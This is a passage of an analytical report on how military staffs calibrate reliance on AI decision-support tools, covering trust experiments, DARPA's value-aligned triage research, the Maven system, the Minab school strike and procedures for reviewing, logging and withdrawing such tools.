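A headquarters should weigh the errors the method prevents against those it adds before copying it. Decisions made with the method were about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so in 100 cases people using the method would reject good advice about eight fewer times and accept bad advice nearly three more times. If accepting bad advice is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting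 good advice, the method does more harm than good.

The method also relies on choices with only two possible answers. Two officers and a program choosing among A, B and C could give three different answers. An officer can pick from a list in a couple of minutes, but drawing up her own plan first might take the ninety minutes the software was meant to save.

### Confidence displays and track records

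An officer can read a confidence figure in seconds, but there is little evidence that it corrects her reliance on the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing one did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together, and Raees and Papangelis list displays of uncertainty among the interventions with no effect. Some participants in the study of varied explanations, however, said they used the stated sources of uncertainty to decide when to trust the system less. It may therefore help to tell the officer the source of the uncertainty, such as the state of the ford, instead of giving her only a percentage.

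A track record broken down by situation shows her where the software is less reliable. Suppose 55 of its 60 road plans were sound, but only 25 of its 40 helicopter plans. The overall rate is still 80 percent, but she now knows to spend her time checking the helicopter plans. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) offers a theoretical reason to print people's own success rate beside the software's. In its model, learning an adviser's accuracy changes what people do mainly when that accuracy is higher than their own.

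A record of the system's performance must use categories that the officer can recognise. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models people who decide whether to hand a task to a machine but can't tell some cases apart. They treat those cases alike, so they delegate too much in some and too little in others. If the system's helicopter plans fail only when one fuel pump serves two aircraft, a record labelled "helicopters" will make the officer too suspicious of the other helicopter plans.

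Narrower categories need more data. With 20 plans in each of five categories, a success rate of 80 percent in any one category would be uncertain by roughly 17 points either way. An officer can read the record in a few seconds, but it could take months to build, and a major software update may make the old figures useless.

### Training on failures and repairing trust

Officers can be trained on the software's past mistakes, but there is little good evidence that this corrects how much they rely on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training people to oversee AI seem inconsistent. Laboratory studies also show little about trained professionals, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

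A headquarters can find out whether its training works by retesting officers afterward. Suppose X spends two hours on examples of bad plans and then accepts 60 sound plans and six unsound ones. She now misses far fewer bad plans, and if accepting an unsound plan counts ten times as much as rejecting a sound one, her weighted error score falls from 162 to 80. But her d′ rose only from 1.12 to 1.20, so the course made her more suspicious without making her noticeably better at finding faults. That may still be worth two hours, but the next course should teach her what to look for.

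The retest must use different faults from the training, or an officer may just remember the answers. It also needs a comparison group. Officers chosen for training because they scored badly will tend to score better next time even without training, since part of a bad score is bad luck. Training half of them now and the other half after the retest provides that group without adding teaching time.

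Trust repair is for an officer who rejects sound plans because the software once failed her. An apology or a general assurance that the fault is fixed can only change her overall willingness to accept its plans. It is more useful to tell her, for example, that the map showed a fallen bridge as standing, that this affected only routes across that river, and that someone corrected it at 18:00. She can then trust the system's plans for the northern road again without trusting every plan it proposes.

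There is little direct evidence on how fast reliance recovers. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* set out to test a prediction, based on an earlier experiment, that trust falls even among people whose automation is improving. Patton and Wickens's finding suggests that after a repair, officers may rate the software as trustworthy again well before they go back to using it. Ten fresh test plans, which take 20 minutes, would at least show whether an officer is still rejecting nearly everything.

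### The CAE and Dstl trial

Few public experiments have tested a course-of-action assistant on people. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes one by the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated site, responding to intruders, attacks and false alarms. They commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

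The assistant consisted of three language models. One took about two minutes to write an overall plan at the start. Another suggested the next step within about ten seconds whenever the situation changed, and a third answered questions. Each participant faced both light and heavy loads of threats, with and without the assistant, in varying order.

| | 5 threats, alone | 5 threats, with assistant | 14 threats, alone | 14 threats, with assistant |
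|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42% | 41% |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 39 | 51 | 66 | 71 |

The paper describes performance as comparable across conditions, but under the heavy load, people with the assistant investigated about two fewer threats out of 14, a statistically significant drop. Eye-tracking suggests that reading the assistant's advice kept participants from watching the simulation, as it would keep an officer from watching the map. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation.

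The researchers thought the assistant's suggestions were mostly credible, though it invented a main entrance and confirmed that extra armed units were available when there were none. The test used ten novices and a fairly simple task, so it can't show how trained officers would fare, and the researchers admit they had done little work on the interface. Still, CAE was testing its own assistant on its own staff, so it had no obvious reason to make the result look worse.

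Participants' trust scores fell from 70 under the light load to 52.5 under the heavy one. Yet they asked the assistant about as many questions and spent a similar amount of time looking at it, which is another case where trust changed but behaviour barely did. Price and colleagues didn't score the accuracy of each suggestion, so we can't tell whether participants ignored good advice or followed bad advice. The simulation already logs which units people send and when, so a repeat of the trial could measure both errors if the researchers included a few suggestions they knew to be wrong.

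## Matching the system to an officer's values where no answer is clearly right

A test for over- and under-reliance needs plans that competent people agree are sound or unsound, but some decisions in the evacuation have no agreed answer. Under option C, the second helicopter trip may fail, so someone must decide which 30 patients go first. They could be those closest to death, those most likely to recover, or those the medics have already prepared for the flight. Two experienced doctors can disagree about this without either being wrong.

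DARPA's *In the Moment* describes a research programme of the same name on decisions with no clearly right answer. The programme investigates whether people delegate more willingly to an AI that is aligned with them as individuals, which in practice means that it shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned two phases over three and a half years, both on medical triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first. The second phase, which began in April 2025, also covers cybersecurity. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, treats trust as willingness to delegate, which experimenters can observe.

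The programme aims to do more than support decisions. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes its goal of algorithms that take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", meaning that no person supervises each decision. An officer would instead check the system beforehand, when she decides whether to delegate to it.

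### Describing how a person decides

Researchers first need a list of the ways competent people differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) draws six attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios and labelled the possible choices in each as high or low on an attribute.

| Attribute | What a person high on it does | Scenarios |
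|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules, even when that seems to waste time | 3 |
| Fairness | Gives nobody priority for status, friendship or past conduct | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse expected result if the outcome is more predictable | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or weren't to blame for their injuries | 12 |
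| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from some | 21 |

In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief is more badly hurt, and the medic must choose whom to treat. Someone high on moral desert would start with the other person.

One answer reveals little about a person, so measuring a profile takes many such choices. DARPA (2023) assigned this measurement to Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Soar Technology's Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) combined psychological questionnaires with short scenarios called probes. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but used fewer and smoothed the results statistically. If an officer would favour the larger group of patients 70 percent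 of the time, ten probes would estimate that rate to within about 28 percentage points, and 40 probes to within about 14.

Cohn and colleagues treat a profile as a spread of choices, because people don't always decide the same way. They compare a person's spread with an AI's by calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

In a simplified case with two choices, p is how often the person makes each choice and q is how often the AI does. The score is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If an officer favours the larger group 80 percent of the time, an AI that does so half the time scores 0.07, and one that does so 20 percent of the time scores 0.28.

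A score of 0 doesn't mean that the officer and the AI make the same decisions. If each favours the larger group in 80 percent of cases, but independently of the other, they agree in only 68 percent of cases. The AI could match her profile perfectly and still put patients on the first trip whom she would have left for the second.

### Steering a language model

Kitware, the company that employs Hu, builds algorithms that researchers can adjust to match a profile. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents Kitware's open-source software for doing this with language models. The prompt defines an attribute and describes how a person high or low on it behaves. The model then writes out its reasoning and picks one of the choices, without retraining.

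In the thief scenario, the model Mistral 7B first chose to treat the thief because the thief's injuries were worse. When prompted to value moral desert highly, it chose the other person, citing their greater "moral merit".

Ravichandran and colleagues tested each model on every scenario twice, once with a high target and once with a low one. An unsteered model gives the same answer both times, so it is right once and scores about 50 percent.

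| Model | Average accuracy when steered | Weakest attribute | Strongest attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | Risk aversion, 56.3% | Continuing care, 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | Risk aversion, 50.0% | Continuing care and moral desert, 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.3% | Utilitarianism, 64.3% | Risk aversion, 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1% | Risk aversion, 62.5% | Fairness and protocol focus, 83.3% |
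| Kaleido-XXL, built to judge values | 82.6% | Fairness, 50.0% | Protocol focus, 100% |

Larger models were not reliably easier to steer, and Mistral did worst on the attribute that Qwen did best on. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Protocol focus has only three scenarios, so 83.3 percent means five right answers out of six.

Asking a model repeatedly helps match its choices to a target. Hu and colleagues sampled each model five times with the prompt for the target and five times with the prompt for its opposite, then counted the first five answers as votes for a choice and the other five as votes against. Their best model, Llama 2 13B, reached 83.0 percent for high targets and 86.4 percent for low ones, but the method needs ten answers per decision.

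*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports frequent alignment errors in the original dataset, which it revises and expands to 200 examples. On the new version, GPT-4o matched high targets 88 percent of the time but low ones only 22 percent, so it mostly made the "high" choice whatever its instructions. Having the model break each decision into scored factors raised the low figure to 68 percent. Newer models may do better, but a buyer should test both ends of every attribute, because an officer at the low end could otherwise get a system that doesn't match their values.

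Kitware later gave the language model a smaller role. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model rates how strongly each choice expresses each attribute, and a formula selects the choice closest to the person's profile. Suppose an officer scores 0.3 on moral desert, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other person first at 0.9. The first rating is 0.2 away from her score and the second is 0.6 away, so the formula selects treating the thief first. She can inspect and dispute the ratings.

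### Whether medics delegate to it

As the final step, Turek planned to show triage professionals decisions by an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without saying who or what made each, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to (I-Connect007, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*).

The main public results from the United States are in undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The analysis covers 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person on up to four attributes: favouring patients who weren't to blame, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Each participant then rated decisions by AIs that closely resembled them,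 hardly resembled them, or were untuned and so resembled them only by chance.

Participants trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to pick one AI to delegate to, those who delegated chose the aligned one over the untuned one 85 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because even a slight preference can settle a forced choice. But a forced choice doesn't measure how many medics would rather have kept the decision themselves, which a headquarters needs to know.

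The same confusion affects the programme's target. One Kitware account says the target is to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same figures as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, a far more ambitious goal that the forced choices can't test.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a 2025 journal article, supports the link between shared attributes and trust. So does the pilot study by Smith and colleagues, in which 263 civilians with no medical training judged AI triage decisions. Participants had 87 percent greater odds of giving a higher trust rating when the AI made the same choice they did. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so they did little to help anyone reconsider.

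Britain ran its own trial in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The participants included medics from 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, an airborne forces history site. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes how the researchers first measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios, then in simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. They looked at four:

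- whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first
- whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable
- how much weight they gave to patients' likely quality of life
- how much weight they gave to quantity of life

Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate to them. The medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with the participant, and the researchers revealed this only after the exercise. As of early October 2026, the results did not appear to be public, including how many people took part or how often they delegated.

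Concealing from participants that they are dealing with an AI keeps their general opinions about machines out of the measurement, but it may also exaggerate the effect of alignment. *Value Alignment Effect in Human-AI Versus Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) reports an experiment with 116 people in which shared values mattered less with an AI partner than with a human one when the decision was a value judgement. An officer in a headquarters will know that she is dealing with software, so half the participants in a second trial should be told at the start.

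### Similarity and competence

An officer may trust a system because it resembles her, even if it is bad at triage. Its profile is also based on what she does, including her mistakes. If she stays too long with her first patient because she finds it hard to walk away, the probes will record a high score for continuing care, and the system will stay too long as well. She is unlikely to notice the fault when she reviews its decisions, because she would have made the same ones.

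Tailored explanations could make such faults harder to catch. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a person's own criteria can steer that person's decisions, especially when the explanations are plausible but inaccurate.

Supporters of alignment can reply that people have always delegated difficult decisions to others who share their judgement. Commanders state their intent so that subordinates who lose contact can act as the commander would want. A surgeon going off shift would rather leave triage to a colleague whose priorities she knows. If no fact can prove the colleague's choice wrong, she can reasonably ask whether she would have made the same one.

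That reply is correct but incomplete, because the surgeon also knows that her colleague is qualified. Triage includes many questions with right answers, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation must balance shared values against accuracy and the range of actions available. Suppose one system shares the officer's priorities in 95 percent of cases but misjudges injuries in 20 percent, while another shares them in 85 percent and misjudges injuries in 5 percent. If these failures are independent and either one spoils the decision, the first system does what the officer would want 76 percent of the time and the second 81 percent.

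A headquarters should therefore test a system on cases with known answers before it considers whose priorities the system shares. It should also limit what it delegates. The same paper concludes that delegating one kind of problem to an agent can make sense despite significant misalignment, but trusting it with every kind requires near-perfect alignment. An officer might let the software decide the loading order but not choose between the helicopters and the road.

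She should check its reasons as well. She and the system might pick the same 30 patients, she because they were the sickest and the system because they belong to her brigade. On another night, they would pick different patients. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a design that could expose this difference, in which each participant meets three AI advisers. One matches both the participant's decisions and reasons, another only the decisions, and the third only the reasons.

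### Whose priorities should govern

The law should come first, because it already rules out some of the priorities that these systems can copy. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. The model that treated the less injured person ahead of the thief had followed its instructions correctly, but it would break that rule if it treated a lightly wounded defender ahead of a badly wounded attacker.

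*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds a steerable model has to decide which attributes users may steer, and may want to disallow some. In triage, the software should never act on an officer's preference for her own side. Measuring that preference could still be useful, since an officer who learns she has it can guard against it.

Within the law, the commander has a better claim than the officer on duty to have the software match her values. If it matched the values of whoever was on duty, a patient's place in the queue could change with the shift. The commander is also responsible for the result, and she already sets the weights the software uses to rank options. A measured profile is also a set of weights, but it is inferred from behaviour, so it can include preferences that nobody would put in a written order.

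That leaves the officer's own profile for cases that the commander's guidance doesn't cover and that nobody has time to refer upwards. The software could also use the profile for comparison, ranking the patients by the commander's priorities and marking where the officer would usually choose differently, so that she can object before the first helicopter leaves. Her objection then has to reach somebody with the authority to change the ranking. *When Disagreement Matters* similarly argues that alignment in national-security AI generally depends on contracts and forums as well as on how a model behaves.

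The vendor may also influence the system. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish steering by a system's users from steering by its creator. A contract should state whether the vendor can change the profile settings after delivery and who must approve any change.

DARPA is paying for further work on predicting how individuals decide. In April 2026, CoVar, a small American AI company, announced a contract under an effort called Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making (CoVar, 2026). The company plans a plug-in that would align AI systems with the personalities of important decision-makers, but has published no results. If the plug-in works, an enemy who obtained a commander's personality profile could use it to predict which option she would choose,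 so a headquarters would have to guard the profile as closely as the plan.

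## Running the procedure in a working headquarters

The cadets and students in the experiments could accept a bad plan without anyone dying. In 2026, American headquarters used decision support systems in a war with Iran, where bad plans could kill people. The public evidence about how that went is much weaker than the laboratory evidence, because it comes mainly from official statements, company publicity and leaks.

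### What the Pentagon has fielded

Agent Network, launched on 25 June 2026, comes closest to a planner that proposes courses of action. Its agents are programs that carry out a string of tasks without a person prompting each one. Officials say the network will help recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. By late 2026 there was no public sign of test results, so outsiders can't tell what share of its options would work.

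The Maven Smart System is older and much more widely used. The software company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. Maven puts satellite images, radar, ship trackers and classified intelligence on one screen, and uses image recognition to find and sort possible targets. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had more than 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

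GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial language models. In May, Stanley said the platform had 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in 40. By July it had 1.7 million users and over 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Some users may have been trained elsewhere, but given these figures, most officers who ask a model for a plan have probably had little instruction in checking it.

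The fullest account of a headquarters at work comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and wounded personnel. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that the command put data specialists on its operations floor when the war began. Staff brought them problems, and the specialists aimed to deliver a first working tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 tools in two weeks. One took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. That job had previously taken four or five people hours.

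The tool informs the commander but doesn't rank options, which limits the harm it can do. However, the account comes from the command's own data chief and includes no error rate, and a tool built in a day can't have had much testing. The command could estimate the tool's accuracy with little effort by having someone count the late flights by hand one morning a week.

Companies claim more than officials do. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) of Scale AI describe, much of it in the future tense, agents that will run thousands of simulations overnight and produce "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. The MA-Bench results, mostly from researchers at the same company, were far more modest. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which a chatbot offers a commander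 a choice of an airstrike, artillery or a ground team. It doesn't establish that any headquarters has chosen between options this way.

Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a technical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software firm SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it processes, so it will make things up when a task needs more. An agent can avoid some of this by passing the calculation to a simulator, so the objection is strongest where the language model does the ranking itself. A defence intelligence security official who spoke to Washington Technology expected that governing all of the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

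### The case for speed

Slow planning is also risky. If the evacuation staff spend an extra half-hour debating the northern road, the convoy has half an hour less to recover from a breakdown. In combat the enemy also moves, so a plan that suited its position at midnight may be useless by 2 a.m.

Stanley contrasts the Iran campaign with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts went through drone footage by hand and could do more only by hiring more people. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the Army's 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that with a shared data layer, his commander decides on current information and the result goes straight back to the units.

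Large headquarters are also targets. On 1 March an Iranian drone hit an operations centre in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Software that lets a smaller staff do the same work would make a command post easier to hide and move. The attack is weaker evidence that headquarters need to plan faster, since nobody detected the drone and survivors complained about thin fortifications.

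The official figures for time saved are hard to use. Stanley says AI compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that it cut the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours, but he doesn't define either measure.

A headquarters can use some of the time that software saves to check the plan. If software drafts an evacuation plan in one minute instead of ninety, the staff can take half an hour to test its assumptions and still finish almost an hour earlier. A headquarters that buys the software for its speed therefore still needs a separate reason to cut the review.

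### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound.

Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to unnamed officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry. According to their account, as relayed in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017 and play markings by 2018. An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later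 years, but the database still didn't change.

The officials say some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that staff took hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, and that much of this work now takes minutes. Nobody from the teams that work to limit civilian harm reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended its programme in 2025 for reducing such harm.

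Accounts of the software's role differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI decided on its own to attack a school, and that Central Command's commander says people make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a target that a person then approves. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

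It isn't clear that the strike was a case of over-reliance. The 2019 note was evidence of the error, but it may never have been shown to anyone who approved the target. If it wasn't, the main failures were an out-of-date database and a process with no step for checking how old the data was. Reviews done under less time pressure had also left the entry uncorrected. The haste in February may only have removed the last chances to notice the error, though those chances were good because the building was operating openly as a school.

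After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A source told Bloomberg that the tool had already found some anomalies. But it can't find a note in a system it doesn't read, and staff who expected Maven to catch stale data may now expect the same of the new tool.

The inquiry's report could resolve some of these questions. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, while a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. By early December there was no public sign that it had been released.

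### Whether people can verify targets at that pace

Five witnesses discussed this problem at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, recorded in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They came from human rights groups and research institutes, and none represented the Pentagon or a vendor.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that it can become hard to tell afterwards whether a person exercised any real judgement before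 a strike.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He would ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Small changes in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output. In his view, software that only advises may therefore need more scrutiny than a simple automatic weapon.

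None of this testimony includes a measurement of how long a proper check takes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. One person can't verify targets at that rate. But if each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks need 167 hours of work, which seven officers working around the clock could do in a day. Staff also choose many targets before a war starts. The pace alone therefore doesn't rule out checking, but checking requires enough qualified people and access to the right data. The Minab error might have taken much longer than ten minutes to find if nobody had linked the two systems.

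### How much review each decision gets

A headquarters needs to settle the amount of review before an operation, because under pressure the officer on duty will tend to choose the shortest one. The time should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. For the evacuation, a commander might issue a table like this:

| Decision | Can the staff undo it? | Who may accept the software's advice | Minimum check |
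|---|---|---|---|
| Departure times | Yes, until the vehicles leave | Duty officer | Compare with the vehicle list |
| Northern road instead of direct road | Early in the drive | Operations officer | Call someone who can see the ford |
| Helicopters | With difficulty, because other casualties may lose their aircraft | Commander | Call the airfield about refuelling, and whoever else needs the aircraft |
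| Strike on a building that threatens the road | No | Commander, with a legal adviser | Get recent evidence of the building's use from outside the target database |

The last column lists actions rather than minimum times because staff could easily meet a ten-minute rule by leaving a screen open. They still have to set aside time for each action, and the review of 6,000 options showed that ten seconds per plan isn't enough.

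The commander should also decide what happens when nobody can finish the check in time. If the patients will die where they are, the convoy should probably leave on an unchecked plan. An unchecked strike should normally wait, unless troops are under attack and the strike is their only defence.

Army Cyber Command gives its AI agents more autonomy only as they prove reliable. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people check the agents' work every day, retrain them where necessary and decide task by task what they may do alone. In October 2026 a person still oversaw all of the agents' work. This is a sensible way to extend authority, but network defence produces many similar cases and quick feedback, whereas a division may order an evacuation like this one twice a year and would need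 test problems to build up a comparable record.

### Who answers for the decision, and what the log contains

The commander is responsible for accepting the AI's advice. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an opinion article, argues that a commander must take responsibility for every authority and risk she gives an agent, because software can't be held accountable. That principle covers her decision, but she can't personally inspect the databases behind it. In the accounts of Minab, the staff expected Maven to find stale intelligence, while Maven's maker says it isn't responsible for finding such faults.

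A headquarters can close that gap by naming one person for each source of data. For the evacuation, an engineer officer would answer for the bridges on the map and how recently someone had confirmed them. An officer who finds a serious fault in Maven also needs to know whom to call higher up, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November who directed the programme.

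Investigators can assign responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct what each person knew. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* recommends that buyers insist on software that logs why it chose one course of action over another. For a formula, that is easy. A language model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it, so the log should hold enough to run the case again:

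- the data the software used, with the date of each item, and the versions of the software and model
- the weights, the scores and the options that ranked lower
- what the officer opened before deciding, whether she accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and her reason in a sentence
- what happened afterwards

Such a log would show whether a warning like the 2019 note reached anybody who could act on it. It could also make officers defensive. If they know investigators will check which reports they opened, some will open every report without reading it. Keeping routine reviews of the log separate from discipline would reduce that temptation, though nobody could promise that separation after a disaster.

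### Withdrawing the tool

Staff under pressure will be reluctant to give up a fast tool, so they need to agree in advance on a rule for suspending it. Suppose a tool normally produces 97 percent sound plans, and planners check a random sample of 30 each week. The headquarters could suspend the tool when four or more of the 30 are unsound. If the tool is still working as usual, this will happen in about 1.2 percent of weeks, or roughly once every 20 months. If the share of sound plans has fallen to 85 percent, the rule will trigger a suspension within a week about 68 percent of the time, and within two weeks about 90 percent of the time.

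The staff should act on some faults without waiting for the weekly sample. One plan that crosses the fallen bridge is reason enough to stop using the tool for routes over that river, though the staff can keep using its other plans. They should also repeat the tests before relying on a new version of the model.

The headquarters may also lose access to a tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. Networks fail, and an enemy will try to disrupt them. A supplier can also get into a dispute with the government. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models run inside some of Palantir's software, refused to give the government unrestricted use of them. NDTV reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company's products a "supply-chain risk", and that Anthropic sued.

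Consolidation makes any such loss worse, because one failure can take down the map, the vehicle list and the planning software together. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems and is spreading into logistics and simulation. A single system is easier to use, but the evacuation staff should keep a printed or offline copy of the current plan, the assumptions behind it, the phone numbers for checking those assumptions and one fallback route, and update it every few hours.

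### Smaller staffs and lost skills

If software drafts the plans, a headquarters may not need as many planners. *The Machine Staff* (2026), an article in War on the Rocks, proposes cutting the part of a staff that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. The first jobs to be cut would be collecting data and assembling briefings. The article cites an Army finding that commanders often leave briefings without what they need to make a decision, because the staff have presented raw data instead of analysis. It also proposes trying the idea in one headquarters before changing the rest.

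The article also warns that a small staff may not cope with losing its network or a section chief in the middle of a crisis. Suppose each logistics officer is asleep, travelling or wounded 20 percent of the time. A headquarters with one such officer has nobody to check fuel plans during that time. With two, the gap falls to 4 percent if their absences are unrelated. A second officer adds no protection against a drone strike if both work in the same tent, so they should work in different places.

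When a staff stops examining the situation for itself, an enemy can also deceive it with decoys and false signals placed for the software to find. The article adds that Chinese procurement documents present decision support partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the officer corps. It predicts that this will make Chinese headquarters easier to deceive, and advises the United States against the same approach.

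Dividing staff into people who produce information and people who challenge it could make it harder to train future challengers. Many of today's challengers learned to recognize a bad estimate by producing estimates themselves, including bad ones. If software takes over the junior work, a headquarters can rely for years on its staff's existing experience before finding that nobody below the rank of colonel has planned an evacuation by hand.

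Planning some of the work by hand would slow the loss of officers' planning skills. In a headquarters with 20 planning problems a week, officers could solve two before opening the software, which would take about three hours at ninety minutes each. They would stay able to plan without a network, and the headquarters could regularly check both their plans and the machine's by comparing them. Junior officers should solve some of these problems, even though senior officers would finish sooner. Training on the software's typical faults can add to this practice but can't replace it.

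### Working with allies

Most large American operations include other countries, whose forces bring their own networks, secrecy rules and limits on what they may do. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, notes that staffs track these limits in "enormous spreadsheets". It identifies four uses for decision support: building a shared picture of the battlefield, supporting decisions on targets, speeding up the release of information to allies, and translation.

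In the evacuation, an ally might supply the helicopters but forbid its crews to fly over one district. Software given this restriction could remove or reroute option C before anyone chose it, whereas a tired officer might miss the restriction in row 400 of a spreadsheet. But if the software ranks the northern road first because of a secret American report, the allied officer on the staff may not be allowed to see the reason, and would then have to accept or reject the plan without checking it. The staff could give her the relevant fact, such as "road open at 21:40", without revealing the source.

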